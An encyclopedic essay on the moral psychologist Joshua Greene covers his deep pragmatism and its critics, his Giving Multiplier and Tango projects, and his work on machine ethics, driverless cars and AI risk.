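To settle disputes between moralities, Greene proposes a metamorality, a higher-level system that does for groups what morality does for individuals. He wants it to have a common currency for weighing one group's values against another's. In his conversation with Carroll, he looked for this currency by asking why people care about things. You go to work because you have to pay the rent, and you pay the rent because it is cold outside. Being cold is painful, and if someone asks what is wrong with pain, you have no further answer. Greene thinks such questions almost always end with the quality of somebody's experience, and counting everyone's experience equally gives utilitarianism.

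Greene prefers to call his utilitarianism deep pragmatism, partly because "utilitarian" makes people think of merely functional things, such as parking garages. The name also refers to how he applies the theory. He recommends trusting your moral feelings when your own interests conflict with your group's, but distrusting them when groups conflict and asking which policy would work best. He is also more tolerant of talk of rights in *Moral Tribes* than he was in his dissertation. He accepts it where a society has settled the question, as with slavery, but thinks that in a live dispute it mostly serves to end the discussion.

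### Nagel's and Wright's objections

The philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed *Moral Tribes* for *The New Republic* in "You Can't Learn About Morality from Brain Scans". He objected that Greene moves too quickly from the need for an impartial morality to utilitarianism. Kant asked whether everyone could act on the same principle, and John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Both methods treat everyone as equals without adding up happiness, and both protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good.

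Greene could answer that trade-offs between groups require a common measure. But people often settle disputes without one. They vote, divide the territory or agree on a list of rights that no majority may override. With a common measure, they could work out which compromise produces the most well-being, but those who disagree about whether well-being is what matters may prefer a fair procedure to a calculation.

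Greene later took up Rawls's method with Bazerman and Karen Huang, a doctoral student. In experiments published in 2019, they asked people to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision. In the footbridge case, that means a five-in-six chance of being on the track and a one-in-six chance of being the man on the bridge. People who had first considered what they would want in that position were more likely to approve of saving the greater number. This shows that one kind of impartial reasoning can lead people toward utilitarian answers, but the result depends on the equal odds. Rawls deliberately gave his imaginary choosers no odds, and argued that they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. So Nagel's point still holds, because impartial reasoning can lead to either conclusion.

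In *The Atlantic*, the journalist Robert Wright questioned Greene's diagnosis. The Uehiro Centre's *What Fuels the Fighting*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, discusses his claim that the world's worst conflicts are about disputed facts more than disputed values. Two nations may agree that starting a war is wrong but disagree about who started theirs. Wright thinks that people see the facts in a way that favors their own side, whatever moral theory they hold. He points to experiments in which researchers divided people into two groups at random, and the members immediately favored their own group even though they knew the division was meaningless. He would rather encourage the tolerant ideas already in each tribe's tradition than try to convert every tribe to utilitarianism.

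Greene had anticipated some of this. In the book he discusses what he calls biased fairness, including experiments in which people who argued one side of a mock lawsuit came to think that a fair settlement would favor that side. But the bias is a problem for his remedy too. If each side misjudges the facts in its own favor, each will also misjudge which policy would produce the most well-being, so using well-being as a common currency will not help them much to agree.

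Steven Kraaijeveld and Hanno Sauer (2019) raised a further difficulty about moral truth. Greene offers deep pragmatism as a practical agreement that needs no moral facts, but he also tells us to distrust some moral intuitions as unreliable. If there are no moral facts for an intuition to get wrong, it is unclear what makes it unreliable. Greene could reply that these intuitions lead to results we dislike on reflection, but that assumes people with different moralities will dislike the same results.

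### Giving Multiplier

Greene told the Harvard Gazette in *Social media fueled divisions. Teaming up may help heal* (2025) that he was happy with *Moral Tribes* but that it "offered little practical guidance for real-world problem-solving". This led to what he called "a kind of reckoning" about how to spend his time, and he began to develop tools that people could use.

The first concerned charity. In Harvard Magazine's *Making Charitable Giving More Competent* (2023), Greene compares two ways of helping people with poor sight. Training a guide dog in the United States costs about $50,000. Surgery for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, costs less than $100 in some countries. A utilitarian would pay for the surgery, but most people give to causes they feel connected to. Telling them they have chosen badly seldom helps, so Greene and Caviola decided to ask donors to support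 both a cause they feel connected to and a more cost-effective one.

They tested the idea by asking 895 people how they would give away an imaginary $100. When people had to choose between their favorite charity and a highly effective one, 18 percent chose the effective one. When they could also split the money equally, 51.6 percent did so, and the total for the effective charity rose by 76 percent, from about $18 per person to about $32. In a second study, people said that splitting a gift felt almost as meaningful as giving all of it to their favorite. Another group rated people who gave only to a favorite charity as warm but not especially competent, and people who gave only to the effective one as the reverse. They rated people who split their gifts highly on both.

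Greene and Caviola turned this into Giving Multiplier, a website they founded in 2020. A donor names a favorite charity, picks a highly effective one from a list and decides how to divide the gift between them. The site then adds matching money. In a 2023 *Science Advances* paper, they found that offering a higher match to people who gave more to the effective charity raised effective donations by another 55 percent. The matching money can come from other donors who want to encourage effective giving, a system they call micromatching.

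The 76 percent figure needs some care because the money in that survey was imaginary and the comparison group could not split it, whereas real donors can support as many charities as they like. The site adds the suggestion, the list and the match. Utilitarianism would require much more of donors, who still give part of the money to a cause that may do far less good. Greene is comfortable with that, because a deep pragmatist is supposed to work with human nature as it is. He also told Carroll that, in practice, utilitarian thinking is much more about giving up something of your own than about sacrificing other people.

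### Tango

Greene's second tool is a quiz game called Tango, which pairs a Democrat with a Republican. His CV lists a grant for a cooperative quiz game as early as 2018. He worked on Tango with Evan DeFilippis, then a graduate student. The software specialist Shankar Ravi and the doctoral student Lucas Woodley joined him later.

The partners are anonymous and agree on answers by text chat. Some questions are about popular culture. Democrats are more likely to know the main characters of *Stranger Things*, and Republicans the family from *Duck Dynasty*. Other questions are about politics and include uncomfortable facts for both sides. People on the left are more likely to know that immigrants commit relatively few crimes, and people on the right that assault-style weapons account for relatively few gun deaths. Teams do better when partners listen to each other, so players have a reason to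 value what a political opponent knows.

This is closer to Wright's diagnosis than to the remedy in *Moral Tribes*. The players do not have to discuss a moral theory, let alone agree on one. They spend an hour on the same team, and the researchers hope this makes each see the other side as less of an enemy. Greene compares it to "two chimps picking bugs out of each other's fur". He thinks people can debate productively only once they feel they are basically on the same side.

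*Defusing political animosity in the United States* (Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues, 2025) reported five experiments, four of them preregistered. In total, 4,493 people played. The Gazette rounded this up to "nearly 5,000", while Harvard's announcement of the Lin chair gave 4,000. Greene's slides for the Harvard Alumni Association, prepared while the paper was under revision, gave 3,218.

People who played with a member of the other party felt warmer toward that party and thought its members had a better opinion of them. They also divided money more equally between the parties. In one test, each player decided how to divide $100, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen player's decision, so generosity could cost real money. These effects lasted up to four months. Players' attitudes to democracy also improved, but the researchers detected that effect for only a week.

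The researchers compared the overall change to undoing about 15 years of growing hostility between the parties. In one experiment with 626 players, feelings toward the other party improved by 9 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, which the alumni slides equate with about 19 years of rising animosity. That works out to roughly half a degree a year, so even a modest change in feeling corresponds to many years. Four months of warmer feelings among people who agreed to play a game is also very different from a country becoming less divided. Still, the effect lasted surprisingly long for one hour with a stranger, and the money test suggests that players were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

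Tango has since spread mainly through universities. More than 1,000 first-year students played it at Harvard's orientation in 2025, and thousands more have played at other American colleges. The team has also run a trial with employees of a Fortune 500 company and tested a version in Israel, and it is working on versions for Northern Ireland and India. The main obstacle to wider use is that both partners have to be online at the same time. Greene's team is developing a free version that anyone could play at any time, which he says could allow Tango to reach millions of people.

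## Machine ethics, 2014 to 2026

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act on moral principles or values. Greene's curriculum vitae lists a talk to a technology and ethics research group at Yale in March 2006, when he was a postdoctoral fellow. In July 2014 he spoke at Google DeepMind, an AI company in London. In January 2015 he joined AI researchers, economists and lawyers at a conference in Puerto Rico organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce extreme risks from technology. The program in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk on the last morning, in a session on law and ethics.

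DeepMind's founders sat on the conference's scientific committee, as did Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist then at the University of Padova. The Future of Life Institute later recommended $275,000 for a project that Rossi led. The institute's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* describes the project as a study of how machines and people could make ethical decisions together. Greene's share at Harvard was $28,494. In spring 2016 he began teaching a course called "Evolving Morality: From Primordial Soup to Superintelligent Machines".

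These records show when Greene took up the subject but not why. In later interviews, he explained how it connects with his research. He said in 2017 that driverless cars had brought trolley problems closer to real life, and in 2019 that studying how people think was "really quite parallel" to trying to build a machine with general intelligence.

### The original value alignment problem

Greene's slides, *Human Morality Features and Bugs*, are undated but almost certainly come from the Puerto Rico talk, since the institute hosts them and its program has a PDF beside his name. The "features" are the feelings that allow selfish individuals to cooperate, and the "bugs" are cases where those feelings respond to the wrong things.

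One bug is sensitivity to distance. In an experiment Greene ran with his student Jay Musen, 68 percent of people accepted a duty to help when the need was close by, but only 34 percent did when it was far away. Another is sensitivity to directness. About 31 percent of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, while 63 percent approved of using a switch to drop him onto the track. In a separate experiment, approval of pushing reached 70 percent when about a million lives were at stake. Greene concluded that the difference between a push and a switch affects people's judgments roughly as much as a million lives do. The comparison is rough because it uses separate experiments, but it shows why he did not want machines simply to copy people's reactions.

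He did not want engineers to ignore those reactions either, because people would be unhappy with the result. This left him asking what moral thinking to put into AI and what moral thinking to use in governing it.

Value alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit human values. This is hard if humans disagree about values, and Greene had already proposed a metamorality to settle disputes between groups with different moralities. He called metamorality "the original value alignment problem" because people had to align their values with one another's long before they had to align a machine's.

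The comparison fits the question of whose values a machine should have. If deep pragmatism cannot win over people who believe in absolute rights, a machine built on it will not satisfy them. But metamorality does not address the technical side of alignment. Even if everyone agreed on a set of values, engineers would still have to find a way to make a machine act on them.

### Why "don't kill" is hard to program

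The grant led to a short paper, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016), by Greene, Rossi, the philosopher John Tasioulas and the computer scientists Kristen Brent Venable and Brian Williams. They offered a research plan and did not build or test a system. The paper won a Blue Sky Ideas award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that year.

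They began with three traditional approaches to ethics. Deontological rules are fairly easy to program but can be too rigid. A utilitarian machine would have to make complex calculations that could easily go wrong. The third approach, which goes back to Aristotle, treats good conduct as a trained disposition that no set of rules can fully capture. A machine might acquire such a disposition through long training, but nobody would know exactly what it had learned, and it is unclear what standard the trainers should use.

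Greene and his colleagues concluded that all three approaches also share a deeper difficulty, because each, in its full form, seems to require something like general intelligence. The rule "Don't kill" does not tell a robot which movements to avoid. Moving an arm forward might close a door or push someone off a bridge, so the robot has to understand the situation well enough to recognize which movements would kill somebody. A utilitarian machine has to work out what actions are open to it, and a virtuous one has to notice which features of the situation matter.

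They proposed to do the programming by adapting existing methods for handling constraints and preferences. The program rejects any plan that violates a hard constraint. A soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees, so the program can weigh it against other considerations. For example, a medical system might prefer a treatment that deals reasonably well with all of a patient's problems to one that cures one and ignores the rest.

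Uncertainty makes hard constraints difficult to use. Any car journey has some chance of killing somebody, so a car that could never risk a death could never leave the garage. The paper's answer was to limit the probability of breaking a rule. If the limit is *δ*, the machine may carry out a plan only if

P(the plan breaks the rule) ≤ *δ*.

This makes the rule usable, but somebody still has to choose *δ*, and that means deciding how much danger to other people is acceptable.

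The project also covered groups of people and machines that make decisions together. Computer scientists often use something like a voting rule to combine the preferences of a group's members. But a vote can produce an unethical result if enough members want one, so the paper proposed making ethical principles part of the procedure. It also borrowed Aristotle's idea of equity, the virtue that lets a judge depart from the letter of the law when a rule would give an unacceptable result or does not cover the case. The paper did not explain how to program equity and left that as a topic for research.

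### Weighing a feeling against a calculation

Greene and his colleagues thought the human brain might suggest a way to combine rules with calculation. They drew on *Integrative moral judgment*, a brain-imaging study by Shenhav and Greene (2014). In the dual-process theory, an emotional response and a calculation can compete, but the theory does not explain how a person then reaches a decision.

The study therefore asked people three questions about moral dilemmas: which action would produce better results, which they would feel worse about doing, and which they found more morally acceptable. The first calls for a utilitarian assessment, and the last requires taking both results and feelings into account.

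Greene and Amitai Shenhav linked the emotional assessment to the amygdala and the overall judgment to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Greene's earlier scans had associated the utilitarian calculation with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. On this account, the ventromedial area weighs the feeling against the calculation. This fits the evidence that patients with damage there are more willing to push, since the damage would stop the feeling from influencing the decision.

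Hu and Jiang (2014), however, noted in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* that the ventromedial area's precise function was still unclear, and suggested that it regulates emotion. Regulating a feeling is a simpler task than judging how far to trust it.

The 2016 paper proposed a similar structure for machines. The lower level has two parts, one that applies simple rules and one that makes limited estimates of costs and benefits. A higher level sets how much weight each part gets. These parts could belong to a single machine or be spread across several.

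In the footbridge case, the first part would apply the rule "don't kill" and reject pushing. The second would compare five deaths with one and recommend pushing. The higher level would then have to choose between these answers. It would follow the rule if it had learned that predictions about stopping trolleys with people's bodies are usually wrong, but it might push if it had learned that its estimates were reliable in such situations.

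The switch case shows a problem with this design. Turning the trolley also kills someone, so "don't kill" forbids that too, and the calculation is again five against one. The machine would therefore have no reason to treat the two cases differently. To judge as most people do, it would need a more detailed rule that distinguishes using a person's body from harming someone as a side effect. The paper allows for this by letting the machine learn more complex rules.

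Learning, however, requires feedback. A machine can check its prediction about the trolley against the outcome, but somebody has to tell it whether pushing was right. The paper's objection to virtue, that nobody knows what standard to teach, also applies to the higher level of its proposed system.

### Do humans have an "ethical subroutine"?

The paper includes a joke that, unfortunately for Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, humans have no "ethical subroutine". Greene had held this view for some time. In an address reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*, he said that the brain has no distinctive moral faculty and that moral judgment relies on systems with other uses as well. Greene and Young (2020) later wrote in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making* that the "moral brain" threatens to take over the whole brain,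 meaning that so many areas contribute to moral judgment that morality may not be a useful category for neuroscience. In Greene's view, moral thinking is unified by its function, which is to make cooperation possible, and not by a mechanism of its own.

*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues, published in October 2026) challenges part of this view. Earlier studies had often compared moral choices with other choices using different pictures or tasks, so any difference in brain activity might have had nothing to do with morality. Zhu's team wanted to compare moral choices with other choices that were as similar as possible.

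People first rated pictures for how serious a moral violation they showed and for how much of a frame they covered. In the scanner, they saw the pictures in pairs. Sometimes they chose the picture with the worse violation, and sometimes the one that covered more space. The researchers measured how close each choice was by subtracting the difference between the person's two ratings from 100. For example, two violations rated 80 and 75 gave a moral conflict of 95.

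The same mathematical model fitted both moral and perceptual choices. In this model, people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, and they gather it more slowly when the options are close. But moral and perceptual conflict produced distinct patterns of brain activity, with opposite effects in the temporoparietal junction, an area often involved in thinking about other people's minds. Zhu and colleagues concluded that moral choices rely on specialized processes that evolved for social life.

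This is good evidence against the idea that the brain handles every close decision in the same way. It does not show that the brain has an ethical subroutine, because the study compared moral choices with judgments of size, and the difference may come from thinking about people in general. A better test would compare moral choices with social choices that have no moral content, such as which of two people looks more tired. The participants also judged how bad other people's actions were rather than deciding what to do themselves.

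The result matters less for engineers than for neuroscientists. To copy human moral judgment in a machine, an engineer needs to know what steps it involves, and the study found that moral and perceptual choices involved similar steps. Even a robot with a special moral module would have to recognize an act of killing before the module could classify it as wrong.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published a survey in *Science* about driverless cars that cannot avoid a fatal crash. In a typical case, a car must either run over a group of pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Most people thought the car should save the larger number and were happy for others to own such cars, but they would rather ride in one that protected its passengers.

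Greene discussed the survey in a commentary in the same issue, "Our Driverless Dilemma". He argued that people have to make their values clear and consistent before they can put them into machines. The survey suggests they are far from doing so, since many respondents wanted a rule for everyone else that they did not want for themselves.

An obvious objection is that driverless cars may be so much safer than human drivers that such crashes will be too rare to worry about. Greene and Rahwan, who was then at the MIT Media Lab, answered this in the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Ethics, the Trolley Problem, and a Twitter Ghost Story* (2017). Rahwan accepted that the objection has some force if we take the trolley problem literally, but he thought the dilemma was a simplified version of choices that drivers make all the time.

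Suppose you are driving with a large truck to your left and a cyclist to your right. Moving a little to the right makes you slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Human drivers do this by instinct, and we seldom blame them for it. The designers of a driverless car have time to think about it in advance, and Rahwan argued that this makes them responsible for doing so.

Greene added that designers can't avoid the question, because a car with no instructions about cyclists will still pass them at some distance. A rule that cyclists have priority is not precise enough. Most people wouldn't wait behind a cyclist for ten minutes to avoid a tiny risk, but they also wouldn't want a car to endanger the cyclist's life by speeding past. Designers have to specify exactly how much priority the car gives, which most people have never had to quantify.

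This is a strong reply to the claim that driverless cars raise no moral questions, but it does less to defend the surveys. Knowing whether someone thinks a car should kill its passenger to save ten people doesn't help much in deciding how much extra risk to a cyclist is worth a minute of a passenger's time. Rahwan's own suggestion was more useful here. He pointed out that some countries had banned metal bull bars on the front of cars after comparisons showed that they protected passengers but killed more pedestrians. Software could have the same effect without anyone noticing, so regulators would need to compare programs and monitor who gets hurt.

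Greene, Huang and Bazerman also tried their method of impartial reasoning on the case of a car that would kill nine pedestrians unless it swerved and killed its passenger. Almost everyone who reasoned this way wanted the car to swerve. As in the footbridge case, they were then more likely to approve of a policy of saving the larger number.

Greene did not think a utilitarian had to insist on self-driving cars that might sacrifice their passengers. In a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Human Cognition and the Nature of Intelligence with Joshua Greene*, he agreed with Bonnefon's team that if people refused to ride in such cars, they would go on driving themselves and more people would die. Cars that favored their passengers could therefore save more lives overall.

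### How brains and networks combine concepts

To follow the rule "don't kill," a machine has to understand who is doing what to whom. Greene and Steven Frankland had been studying this ability in work that was not directly about morality. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Frankland and Greene scanned people reading such sentences and looked for brain areas where the pattern of activity depended on which animal did the chasing.

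A computer program could use the activity in one small region of the temporal lobe to identify, better than chance, who was performing the action in a sentence. This worked even when the sentence was "the cat was chased by the dog", so the region was not just responding to the first word. Activity in a nearby region showed who was being chased.

Greene compared these regions to variables in a computer program. A formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is more efficient than an enormous table of temperatures because it works for any number. Similarly, if the brain has one place for whoever acts and another for whoever is acted upon, a person can understand a giraffe chasing a Komodo dragon without having seen it before. He hoped researchers could build neural networks that do the same thing, compare them with the brain, and use what they learned to improve both.

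In 2017 Greene was a visiting scholar in Stanford's symbolic systems program, where he also spoke about driverless cars. Two years later he coauthored a paper on "recursive routing networks" with several researchers, including Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts of Stanford. Such a network has a set of small modules and learns which to apply to a sentence, and in what order. Like the brain regions in Frankland's work, the modules can be reused and combined in new ways.

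Some of Greene's remarks from this period are out of date. In 2019 he doubted that an algorithm could describe a strange picture, such as one of a goat, a dog and Winston Churchill on roller skates in a rowboat. AI models can now do this easily. He also agreed with researchers who thought general intelligence had to begin with perception and physical interaction rather than large amounts of text. Language models have since learned a great deal from text, which counts against at least the strongest form of that view.

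These models have also changed machine ethics. Developers now rely less on coding constraints in logic and more on training models with written statements of values. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why the company wants them to behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A model that can recognize a killing from a description has overcome much of the difficulty that Greene and his colleagues raised in 2016, but getting it to act reliably on its values is a separate problem. Larkin (2026), in *One effort to safeguard humanity*, reported on a discussion of such constitutions at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and called them a work in progress.

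### Greene's views on the risks of AI

In the 2017 podcast, Greene said that the effect of AI on jobs worried him most. He expected driverless trucks to put millions of people out of work, with no clear replacement for their jobs. As an example, he said tax software had replaced many accountants with a smaller number of programmers and highly skilled experts. If this continued, wealth would go to people whose skills complemented the technology, and everyone else would have less to do. He thought this could deepen political divisions that were already visible.

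His other main worry was government. Technical solutions might deal with particular problems, but he thought the public also needed a government that would distribute the benefits fairly and prevent disasters. He feared that the United States was moving further from having such a government.

Greene was agnostic about whether machines might become a hostile "them". He took the possibility of machines taking over more seriously than some people did, but thought it very uncertain whether anyone then alive would face it. By contrast, a division between a highly paid technological elite and everyone else already existed. He was also hopeful about what AI could do, especially if it gave people everywhere access to excellent medical diagnosis and teaching.

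Greene seems to have said little in public about AI since 2023, and his recent work has mostly concerned charity and political division. In the Inner Cosmos episode *What do brains teach us about morality?* (2025), the neuroscientist David Eagleman asked him where moral instincts fail in the modern world, and suggested climate change, pandemics or the risks of AI as examples. In his answer, Greene discussed pandemics and climate change but not AI.
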